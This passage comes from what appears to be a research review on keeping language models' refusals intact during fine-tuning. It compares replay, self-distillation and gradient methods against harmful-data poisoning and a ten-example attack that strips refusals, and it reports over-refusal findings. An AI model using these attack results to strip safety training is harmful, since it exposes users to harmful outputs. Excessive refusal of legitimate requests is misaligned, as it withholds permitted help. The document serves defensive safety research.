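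All four models ended up safer than they had started, though OLMo 2 only barely, and replay of a model's own behaviour shouldn't achieve that. An ablation on Llama 3 shows where the improvement came from:

| Self-generated data | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 6.3% |
| All answers, unfiltered | 5.9% |
| Filtered requests | 6.0% |
| Filtered requests, unsafe answers removed | 5.0% |
| Filtered requests, unsafe answers replaced by refusals | 0.6% |

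The model's unedited answers barely helped. Removing the unsafe ones prevented about half of the damage from fine-tuning, and only replacing them with refusals brought ASR close to zero. These refusals made up as much as half of the replayed examples, although the model had answered fewer than 10% of the generated requests unsafely. Llama 3 wrote the refusals itself, but only after being told that the requests were harmful, so it was learning to refuse requests it used to answer, which is more new safety training than preservation. On OLMo 2, which had few faults to correct, the unedited answers worked about as well as the full method.

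More replay sometimes made safety worse. When the share of self-generated data rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's attack success rate on one set of disguised requests rose from 0.9% to 8.1% after maths training. The paper attributes this to noise in the extra data. Another possibility is that there were too few replacement refusals to fill the larger share, so ordinary answers diluted them.

The main results don't measure over-refusal, and one example suggests it could be a problem. Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel, and the paper presents this as a failure that needs correcting, though many novelists would consider the request legitimate.

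### Rewriting the customer's answers

The model can also rewrite the customer's data in its own words. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7b-chat each training request with its reference answer and asked it to write its own version of the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on these versions, without any safety examples. For maths, they kept the reference answer whenever the model's version reached a different result.

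The team measured how often the model refused a standard set of harmful requests, with and without an added string of text designed to prevent refusals. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) with the dataset's answers and then with rewritten ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Plain requests | With the added string |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 11.2% |
| Alpaca | 13.5% → 3.9% | 47.3% → 13.9% |
| Dolly | 18.3% → 3.7% | 73.5% → 27.3% |
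| School maths | 17.9% → 12.9% | 45.2% → 34.4% |

Rewriting prevented most of the safety damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly but much less of the damage from the maths data, perhaps because some of the original maths answers stayed in that data. The model still learned the task, with a maths accuracy of 34.4% with rewritten answers and 31.9% without. Refusals were identified by keyword matching, so the exact refusal rates are less reliable than the differences between them.

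### Does the data have to come from the current model?

Yang and colleagues generated their data once, before training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes new answers at every step, which researchers call on-policy data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. When both methods reached the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved older abilities much better.

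Their explanation is that many sets of answers can solve a task, and on-policy training tends to find one close to what the model already does. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task, which explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a toy problem with images. In the toy problem, the researchers could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of answers mattered more than the algorithm.

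None of these tests measured refusals, and a small divergence on maths problems does not directly limit how much the model's answers to harmful requests might change.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety tests, but only as part of an average over five other tasks. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in percentage points. The supervised runs used answers from a larger Llama model.

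| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

An average loss near zero makes a collapse in refusals unlikely, because only large gains on the other tests could have offset it. The average could still hide a modest decline in refusals.

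The same experiments give some evidence against generating data only once. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks after supervised training on its own correct answers to the general-knowledge questions, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers. In tests on two Qwen models, regenerating the answers at the start of each epoch prevented most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues also found a weaker correlation (0.52) between forgetting and KL divergence.

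This seems to contradict the results of Yang et al. and Wu et al., who generated answers once and saw little forgetting. Both teams used LoRA, while the 1-billion-weight model was trained at a high learning rate. In a similar comparison, a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task. Researchers still disagree about how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning must cause, and *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that it causes far less than people think.

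Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score answers, but customers of a fine-tuning service usually upload examples instead. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) avoids the need for scoring by using the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The model trains on its current answers, guided by what it would say if it could see a demonstration. This method has the same name, "self-distillation fine-tuning", as the 2024 method, which rewrites the data once. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes near-seamless learning without forgetting only as something these methods "have claimed".

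### A case from practice

Jupiter-N, released in April 2026, is a version of NVIDIA's 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3 Super adapted for Welsh, British culture and work in a computer terminal. According to *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026), data generated by the original model made up 22% of the training examples. About 8,200 of the roughly 116,000 examples were synthetic replay, which the original model generated from prompts in UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The mixture also included some of Nemotron's own training data, which NVIDIA had published.

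The report measured safety on AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents. The harmful completion rate fell from 78.6% to 73.4% with the model's reasoning switched off and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it on. Both changes are small, and the starting rates were very high.

There is no evidence that replay caused even this improvement. Drayson tested the effect of synthetic replay only on a 4-billion-weight model, and only on instruction following and maths. Replay raised the instruction score from 86.1% to 88.2%, close to the original 88.7%, but did not recover the lost maths accuracy. The large model was also trained lightly, with one pass through the data using LoRA, so its refusals might have survived without replay.

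### Copied faults and drifted models

A provider who replays all of a model's answers preserves its mistakes, as the unedited answers from Llama 3 did. Filtering the answers brings back over-refusal, because the pushes in the earlier example cancel only if training uses every sample. If the provider keeps only refusals, they all push the model toward refusing, even though it wrote them itself.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. The researchers wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion, which it initially did only 9% of the time. A single attempt at generating refusals failed for 20% of the prompts, so they retried those with increasingly forceful methods until almost none were left. Training on these refusals cut unsafe answers on three broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from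 2% to 74%. When they added pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests to the training data, refusals of harmless requests in unseen pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

A student model doesn't always inherit its teacher's over-refusal. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher was a version of the model steered towards refusing, and it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student trained on its signals did not over-refuse on the same instructions. The instructions were ordinary requests, though, and borderline ones might have given a different result.

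Generating refusals is harder when a model has already lost some of its safety training. For reasoning models, *ThinkSafe* (2026) addresses this by adding an instruction to refuse before each harmful request and filtering the answers with a guard model. The instruction works only if the model retains some safety knowledge. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the benefit was larger when such an instruction changed the model's behaviour more often, and warns that models whose safety knowledge has been more heavily overwritten may gain less.

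Fresh answers from the current model seem to cause less forgetting when used as training data for the new task, but fresh safety answers can preserve damage from earlier rounds. A provider should therefore generate the safety answers from the original model and reuse them in every later round, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did with the original model's logits.

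## Which methods did best when tested side by side?

Most results so far come from each method's inventors, who chose their own models, data and judges, so scores are hard to compare between papers. Alssum and colleagues ran six continual-learning methods under the same conditions, then compared three of them with existing safeguards on poisoned data. They rank dark experience replay (DER) first, but its lead over Lisa is small, and results for Lisa conflict in other papers.

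### The models, data and methods

The main experiments used Llama-2-7B, a base model with no safety training, so the researchers first aligned it on 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful requests with detailed refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film reviews (SST2) or 10,000 Python coding tasks. All runs used LoRA with rank 8, three epochs and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

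For methods that need stored safety examples, the number stored was 5% of the number of task examples, or 250 for maths and reviews and 500 for code. These came from the same WildJailbreak data as the safety training. Attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over three public sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

Besides elastic weight consolidation (EWC), A-GEM and DER, the comparison included three methods from other parts of continual learning.

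Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no old examples. It minimises

L_user(θ) + β E‖h_θ(x) − h_safe(x)‖²,

where x is a request from the customer's data and h is the model's last internal state before it computes its output scores. DER holds the model's scores in place on stored safety examples, whereas LwF holds its internal states in place on whatever the customer uploads.

Refresh Learning replays safety examples but adds a small unlearning step before each update to keep the model from memorising them too closely. This step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss and adds some noise. It divides the movement by each weight's Fisher value, so the weights that matter least for safety move most.

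MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the total change from the base model after safety training with the total change after the customer's fine-tuning, and keeps the larger change. If a weight was 0.03 above its base value after safety training and 0.01 below it after fine-tuning, MagMax would keep the change of +0.03. It then multiplies all the chosen changes by a constant and adds them to the base model.

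### Results on harmless data

Each cell gives the ASR, then the task score, in per cent.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
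| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

The three methods that used safety examples during fine-tuning brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 2% on every task. Refresh Learning was the safest, but it lost 8 points of accuracy on film reviews. LwF was nearly as safe without any safety examples. Keeping the model's internal states stable on maths problems was apparently enough to preserve most refusals.

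A-GEM cut ASR after maths training from 66.0% to 0.9%, even though it only projects and never adds the safety gradient to the update. There must have been some conflict to remove, probably once refusals had begun to weaken. The result also counts against the objection, drawn from the measurements of Yi and colleagues, that gradient surgery has little to remove when the data are harmless.

### Results on poisoned data

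Next, the researchers replaced a tenth of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers from BeaverTails. They dropped EWC, MagMax and Refresh Learning and added three safeguards from earlier work: SafeInstr (mixing in safety examples), Lisa and Safe LoRA.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7 / 22.4 | 78.3 / 94.5 | 86.9 / 20.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4 / 23.0 | 72.4 / 94.7 | 35.5 / 18.3 |
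| A-GEM | 16.6 / 20.6 | 15.0 / 94.6 | 6.8 / 17.7 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 94.7 | 7.2 / 19.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.3 |
| DER | 2.3 / 20.8 | 5.9 / 94.3 | 1.7 / 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 / 20.0 | 6.6 / 95.1 | 1.2 / 17.1 |

A-GEM's ASR rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the two objectives, which projection methods are known to handle badly. SafeGrad uses the same projection but also trains on the safety examples, and it did much better on poisoned data in its own tests. The set-ups differ, but the two results suggest that projection needs to be combined with some replay when part of the data is poisoned.

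DER, Lisa and LwF are practically tied in this table, with average ASRs of 3.3%, 3.2% and 3.0%. They separated at higher poison ratios, which the researchers tested only on maths:

| Method | No poison | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

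LwF collapsed between 0.1 and 0.2. The researchers say this happened because matching an older model is hard when the new data look very different from its training data. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the change is so abrupt.

The LwF figures also look odd. At a poison ratio of 0.1, its ASRs on all three tasks match those on harmless data to one decimal place, and two of the three task scores match as well. This could be a coincidence, or the harmless results may have ended up in the poisoned table by mistake. If they did, LwF might already fail at 0.1, and its collapse would be less sudden than it appears.

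### Over-refusal and other models

The researchers also measured how often models refused harmless requests after poisoned fine-tuning, averaged over XSTest and two sets from OR-Bench. After plain fine-tuning, the model refused about 1% of them, because it answered nearly every request, harmful or not. Depending on the task, the refusal rate was 1.4% to 3.0% with LwF, 8.9% to 16.1% with DER, and 8.5% to 23.5% with Lisa. If LwF's ASRs at this poison ratio are right, it had the best balance of all the methods between resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

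The comparison doesn't report how often the aligned model over-refused before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of DER's over-refusal rate is new. DER should mostly preserve the starting model's behavior, as it did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, so some of these needless refusals may come from the original safety training.

The last test repeated the maths experiment on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B:

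| Method | Mistral: ASR | Mistral: maths | Gemma: ASR | Gemma: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.7% | 49.8% | 78.8% | 30.4% |
| LwF | 12.5% | 36.6% | 11.1% | 28.2% |
| Lisa | 19.5% | 48.4% | 0.6% | 21.0% |
| DER | 7.1% | 48.2% | 4.0% | 32.6% |

DER was the only one of the three that did reasonably well on both measures for both models. With Lisa, Mistral gave more harmful answers and Gemma lost a third of its maths score. This is better evidence for DER than the main table of results on poisoned data, where DER had no clear lead.

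### What the ranking can bear

The large differences are probably real. After harmless maths training, DER reduced ASR to 0.5%, compared with 44.8% for EWC, a gap too large for any reasonable amount of noise to reverse. Differences of two or three points could be noise, because the benchmark gives one figure per setting with no spread across random seeds, and in Cao and colleagues' experiments a new seed alone often shifted the result by more than that.

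Tuning could also change the order of the weaker methods. EWC kept 92.2% accuracy on harmless film reviews in this comparison, but only 45.2% when Huang and colleagues compared it with Lisa, and 11.6% when a tenth of the data was harmful. The most likely cause is the strength of EWC's penalty. Learning rates matter too, and Alssum and colleagues used a single rate throughout. *AsFT* (2025), which introduces a method that penalises movement away from the line between a model's base and aligned weights, reports that SafeInstr protected refusals only within a narrow range of learning rates.

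A bigger limitation is that the researchers replayed examples from the dataset they had used for safety training, which people who fine-tune another company's model usually cannot do.

Their aligned model also seems more fragile than vendors' chat models. Harmless maths training raised its ASR to 66.0%, whereas the same kind of data mostly left refusals intact in the vendors' models that Cao and colleagues tested. The effects of a short round of safety training may be easier to lose, and also easier to restore with 250 examples. DER did much worse on the vendor's version of Mistral, which shows that its low ASR also depends on this safety training.

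The benchmark is harder than SafeGrad's in one respect, because its safety examples, poisoned data and test requests came from different datasets. The replayed refusals therefore had to carry over to unfamiliar requests.

### Why do papers disagree about Lisa?

Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data, was among the best methods in this benchmark and among the worst in SafeGrad's. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) tested both Lisa and SafeGrad alongside its own method, and *AsFT* tested Lisa from two starting models. The table compares results on film reviews at a poison ratio of 0.1. The judges and test requests differ, so only large gaps are meaningful.

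| Test | Starting model | Learning rate | Epochs × examples | Plain | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, aligned by researchers | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 × 5,000 | 51.6% | 40.2% |
| Alssum and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, aligned by researchers | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 5,000 | 78.3% | 6.6% |
| Yi and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B chat model | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 × 1,000 | 51.0% | 26.8% |
| *AsFT* | Llama-2-7B chat model | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 × 1,000 | 48.0% | 5.6% |
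| *AsFT* | Llama-2-7B base model | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 × 1,000 | – | 27.6% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen-3.5-4B, aligned by researchers | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 × 1,000 | 43.7% | 42.1% |

The results differ partly because of the task, with most of the gap on film reviews. After maths training in SafeGrad's tests, Lisa's ASR averaged 8.2% over five poison ratios, not far above the 1.8% to 7.1% in the newer benchmark.

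Too few safety examples is an unlikely explanation. Yi and colleagues used 100 safety examples with Lisa for 1,000 customer examples, a larger share than the 5% in the newer benchmark. When Alssum and colleagues cut the number of safety examples from 250 to 50, Lisa's ASR after maths training rose only from 1.8% to 3.1%.

The learning rate fits the table better. Both of Lisa's low scores came at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and all three tests at 1 × 10⁻⁵ gave high scores. Perhaps the safety turns are too weak at the lower rate to undo the damage from the customer's turns. But Lisa also did poorly at the higher rate when it started from a base model.

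The length of training could affect Lisa's results by changing how many turns it gets. With Lisa's default turns of 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps, SafeGrad's 1,000-step tests would have included only one safety turn, at the start, and the newer benchmark's 3,000 steps would allow three. However, the original Lisa experiments ran for 20,000 steps, or twenty rounds, and still ended at 40.2%.

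The best evidence on the starting model comes from *AsFT*. Averaged over four tasks, Lisa's ASR was 28.8% from the base version of Llama-2-7B and 10.8% from the chat version. Even this isn't a clean comparison. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, follow the same set-up and explain that the two versions also used different procedures: the first had an alignment phase before the task phase, and the second had only the later phase. (Their own results for Lisa match those in *AsFT* wherever the two overlap, so they don't count as a separate confirmation.)

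The quality of the safety data may matter as well. Zhang and colleagues report that after harmless maths training, Lisa started from the chat model had an ASR of 14.4%, compared with 8.8% for plain LoRA. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safeguards, shows the same pattern. On harmless data, Lisa's ASR reached 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine, though Lisa was the safest of the three when 30% of the data was harmful. Zhang and colleagues used BeaverTails for Lisa's safety data, and random examples from that collection also made a chat model less safe in the DataRx experiments. With WildJailbreak refusals instead, Lisa's ASR after harmless maths training was zero.

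*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports another weak result for Lisa, a reduction of only 5.5 to 12.5 points on five small models. It attributes the difference from the original paper's results to model size, training budget and test procedure. But the three models whose accuracies it lists scored between 53% and 55% at sorting reviews into two categories. They had barely learned the task, so the test reveals little about either safety or usefulness.

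None of these papers changed one factor at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

### SafeGrad's ranking is unstable too

In Entesari and Fazlyab's film-review test, SafeGrad's attack success rate (ASR) at a poison ratio of 0.1 was 39.3%, 3 points below Lisa's and ten times the 3.9% reported in SafeGrad's own paper. The aligned model's ASR was 35.0% before it saw any customer data, and SafeGrad pulls the model back towards that starting point, so it could hardly score much lower. On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers' safety training raised the rate of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%, so the methods under test were preserving training that had made the model less safe.

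The ranking also changed with model size. When half of the maths data was harmful, Lisa and SafeGrad produced harmful answers at similar rates on both Qwen models. SafeGrad was more accurate in maths on the 4-billion-weight model (54.2% against Lisa's 29.0%), but Lisa was more accurate on the 9-billion-weight model (51.7% against SafeGrad's 31.7%).

Entesari and Fazlyab's own method allows at most 5% of the safety examples to lose more than a set amount of log-probability. It doesn't limit the average loss, because an average can hide a few serious failures. When an update would exceed the 5% limit, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps within it, much as A-GEM does for the average. With half of the data poisoned, it kept the rate of harmful answers close to the aligned model's in all nine combinations of model and task. Task performance suffered most in maths on the smaller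 Qwen model, where accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 63.3% for plain fine-tuning.

Neither this comparison nor the one by Alssum and colleagues includes both DER and SafeGrad. Testing DER, SafeGrad and Lisa on the same vendor-trained chat model, with the same safety examples and several learning rates, would do more to show which works best than another benchmark with a new set-up.

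## Is the refusal erased, or only overridden?

DER, SafeGrad and Lisa all protect refusals while the customer's training is running. That protection is worth the overhead if fine-tuning erases what safety training built, because the provider would otherwise have to repeat it. If fine-tuning only overrides the refusals and leaves the mechanism behind them intact, the provider could train without protection and repair the model afterwards with a few examples.

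### Losing a representation, or losing its link to the output

Continual-learning researchers test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal states. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call forgetting deep when a probe can no longer separate the old classes, and shallow when the probe still can and only the network's output layer gets the answers wrong. In their image classifiers, replaying a few old examples prevented deep forgetting, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more examples, because many different boundaries between classes fit a few stored examples perfectly and most of them are wrong for other images.

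To refuse, a model has to register that the request is harmful, and this has to make a refusal the most likely start to its answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a different direction in the internal states for each step. Pushing the states along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless requests as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing how the models classified the request.

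Cao and colleagues measured both steps after harmless fine-tuning. Their near-perfect results came from the last token of the request. They also read the states a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first word of its answer. There, the original classifier kept a median of only 38% of its separation between harmful and harmless requests in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the other models. The requests a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side. A classifier retrained on the new states kept 67%, so rearrangement of the states does not explain all of the loss.

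The ability to recognize harm therefore survives. This is weaker evidence for intact safety training than it sounds, because models can already tell harmful from harmless requests before any safety training, as Cao and colleagues note. Safety training mainly adds the link from recognition to refusal, and the change appeared in that link.

### Ten examples to break it, ten to repair it

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) repeated the "obedient agent" attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training on ten examples for ten epochs cut the model's safety score (100% minus the attack success rate) from 100% to 0%. They then trained the model for ten epochs on ten harmful requests paired with refusals it had written before the attack, and the score returned to about 99%. They call this spurious forgetting, meaning that performance drops although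 the underlying knowledge remains.

Their main evidence comes from invented biographies. They pretrained a model on facts about 100,000 fictitious people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, the team retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they retrained the model after all the new training. The model couldn't have learned the answers to the test questions from the half it was retrained on, so it must have kept those facts.

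The safety experiment has no such control. Refusing is also more like the habit of answering questions than like the facts, and the habit didn't survive. Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same space as the earlier question training, and concluded that those steps undid that training. By analogy, a model would keep its knowledge of which requests are harmful but lose much of its safety training.

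### What 100 harmless examples do to the Fisher matrix

Guo and colleagues make the most detailed case that fine-tuning overrides refusals. They argue that safety training teaches a model to connect its existing representations of harm to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts the last part of that pathway. Their test of low-conflict examples had already suggested that gradient conflict wasn't the whole cause.

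Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) from zero to 85.7% in a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from zero to 67.0% in a version aligned by direct preference optimisation. Other skills declined less. The score of a Llama model trained on science questions fell from 90.9% to 77.4% after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples.

To locate the damage, the team estimated two Fisher matrices for each block of weights, one from 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and one from 100 science questions paired with answers. The safety Fisher was low-rank, meaning a few combined weight changes accounted for most of its total. In the original chat model, its largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27% for the science Fisher.

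Extra safety training cut the largest safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised the last layer's largest safety eigenvalue 11.2-fold, while fine-tuning on science data raised it only 1.2-fold.

Rising confidence alone could explain the fall, because the researchers used the empirical Fisher, which shrinks as a model grows more confident in its refusals. Going from 90% to 99% confidence would be enough to shrink it a hundredfold, even with no change in how the network produces refusals. A later drop in confidence would raise it again, as in the last layer. Confidence doesn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter, so the difference between layers is probably informative. But the researchers measured the last layer's rise after the refusals had collapsed, so it may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

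### Reading and swapping internal states

Guo and colleagues next used a logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the internal state after each earlier layer and shows which words that state favours. At the position where the answer begins, they computed

margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word.

In the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, the refusal score exceeded the compliance score near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

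This suggests that some refusal signal remains, but not that it affects the answer. The test also used only harmful requests. If the scores of the same words also rose on harmless requests, the rise would reflect a general preference for those openings, not a response to harm.

Activation patching tests cause and effect. The team replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state after a given layer with the safe model's state for the same request, then let the remaining layers run. The effect of a patch is

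(margin after patching − fine-tuned margin) / (safe margin − fine-tuned margin),

so 1 means that the patch restores the whole margin. The effect grew with depth and reached 96.9% at the last layer. The reverse swap made the safe model's margin negative.

The last-layer result is almost guaranteed by the method. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so copying that layer's output state largely determines the scores for the first word. The patch would work just as well if the damage had occurred in layer 1. Replacing only the last layer's weights, while leaving every other layer fine-tuned, would better test where the damage occurred.

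Other studies point to earlier layers. Cao and colleagues read almost the same position and found that models with weakened refusals diverged from the rest between 30% and 69% of the way through the network. Zheng and colleagues blame the bottom layers, at least for their biography model. These studies used different training, so their results don't strictly contradict one another, but the final layer's special role isn't established.

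### Repair with a handful of refusals

Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples. Fifty safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals with a single example. They first fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples, then trained them for ten epochs on one refusal of the request "How can I bypass system security checks?"

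| Model | Original ASR | After harmful training | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The choice of example mattered. On a similarly damaged Llama-2 model, a refusal about malware left the attack success rate at 16.4%, while two general refusals brought it to zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to the low rank of the safety gradient. Its 20 largest components accounted for 86% to 95% of its squared length, and the gradient from one general refusal covered much the same directions as the average gradient over many.

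Guo and colleagues also restored refusals without training, by making each answer start with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, this lowered the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They argue that the models must still have had their safety knowledge, because a fixed phrase adds none.

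However, starting the answer with "I cannot" also works on models that never had safety training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 16.4% in base Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 8.7% in base Gemma-7B. Ordinary text seldom follows "I cannot" with instructions for doing the thing, so the prefix result can't show that safety training survived. The gap between 34.9% and 2.1% is more informative because the phrase and the fine-tuning data were the same. Heavier safety training seems to have left something behind that the phrase could reactivate.

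### Restored or relearned?

Quick recovery of refusals after fine-tuning is consistent with the refusal mechanism having stayed intact, but also with the model relearning it quickly. A model that can already recognise harmful requests and write an apology only has to connect the two, and a low-rank safety gradient would make that fast whether or not the connection had existed before.

A simple mathematical model illustrates what could distinguish the two cases. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let the score for refusing be wh + b. The weight w is the link that safety training built, and b is a general inclination to refuse. Fine-tuning could erase the refusal by removing the link, or override it by leaving the link in place and pushing b far down. Repair then trains only on refusals of harmful requests, which raises w and b equally.

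| Damage | w, b before repair | Harmful refused | w, b after repair | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link erased | 0, −5 | 0.7% | 5, 0 | 99.3% | 50% |
| Link overridden | 10, −15 | 0.7% | 15, −10 | 99.3% | under 0.1% |

The two rows have the same ASR as each other both before and after repair, and only over-refusal distinguishes them. Real models have many more features to learn from, so a link they relearn may be less crude than this one. Still, a repaired model that answers borderline harmless requests would be better evidence of an intact refusal mechanism than a low ASR.

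Guo and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Their tests of general ability have fixed answer options, so a model that refuses too much could still choose correctly. Most scores barely moved during repair, although accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell by 10.6 points in one Llama model and 13.0 in one Qwen model. Zhang and colleagues included MT-Bench, a set of ordinary open-ended questions, and Llama-2 scored 7.15 before repair and 7.16 after. That favours the view that the refusal mechanism was still intact, but this model had been fine-tuned on harmless data and its attack success rate had risen only to 15.4%.

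Another test uses savings, the idea from psychology that if relearning something takes less practice than learning it did the first time, some memory of it must have survived. For refusals, the test is to give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training. The nearest evidence is from Pham and colleagues, who found that the pretrained Llama 3 was more than twice as harmful as the chat version after training on 100 safety examples. Earlier safety training evidently helps, but the pretrained model also had to learn to follow instructions, and the chat model hadn't lost its refusals first.

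After fine-tuning, the model clearly still recognizes harm, and some of the link between recognizing harm and refusing probably survives too. But these experiments don't establish that fine-tuning only overrides the refusal.

### Why LoRA and flatter training protect only for a while

Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with ASAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after training on 100 and then 5,000 Alpaca examples.

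| Starting model | Full | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 75.4% → 71.2% | 2.4% → 44.8% | 63.3% → 68.5% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7% → 74.8% | 24.5% → 58.8% | 77.6% → 67.3% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% → 67.6% | 11.0% → 31.2% | 42.1% → 49.4% |
| Qwen, original | 63.6% → 57.9% | 4.5% → 9.1% | 32.7% → 60.3% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4% → 69.4% | 0.1% → 21.2% | 18.7% → 52.1% |
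| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% → 57.6% | 2.5% → 16.7% | 24.5% → 34.2% |

They argue that LoRA limits how far the weights can move in sensitive directions, while ASAM steers training towards flatter regions. Both keep the output layers from becoming sharp at first, but small changes accumulate over a longer run. This explanation is plausible, though the Fisher measurements cover only full fine-tuning on 100 examples.

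The number of training steps may explain much of LoRA's result. With a batch size of 32 and five epochs, 100 examples give about 20 steps. Since LoRA's correction starts at zero, the model may have changed very little in that time. With 5,000 examples, there are nearly 800 steps. Even then, LoRA kept most of Qwen's refusals, while ASAM helped much less, and hardly at all on Llama without the 10,000 safety examples.

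### Repairing afterwards or protecting throughout

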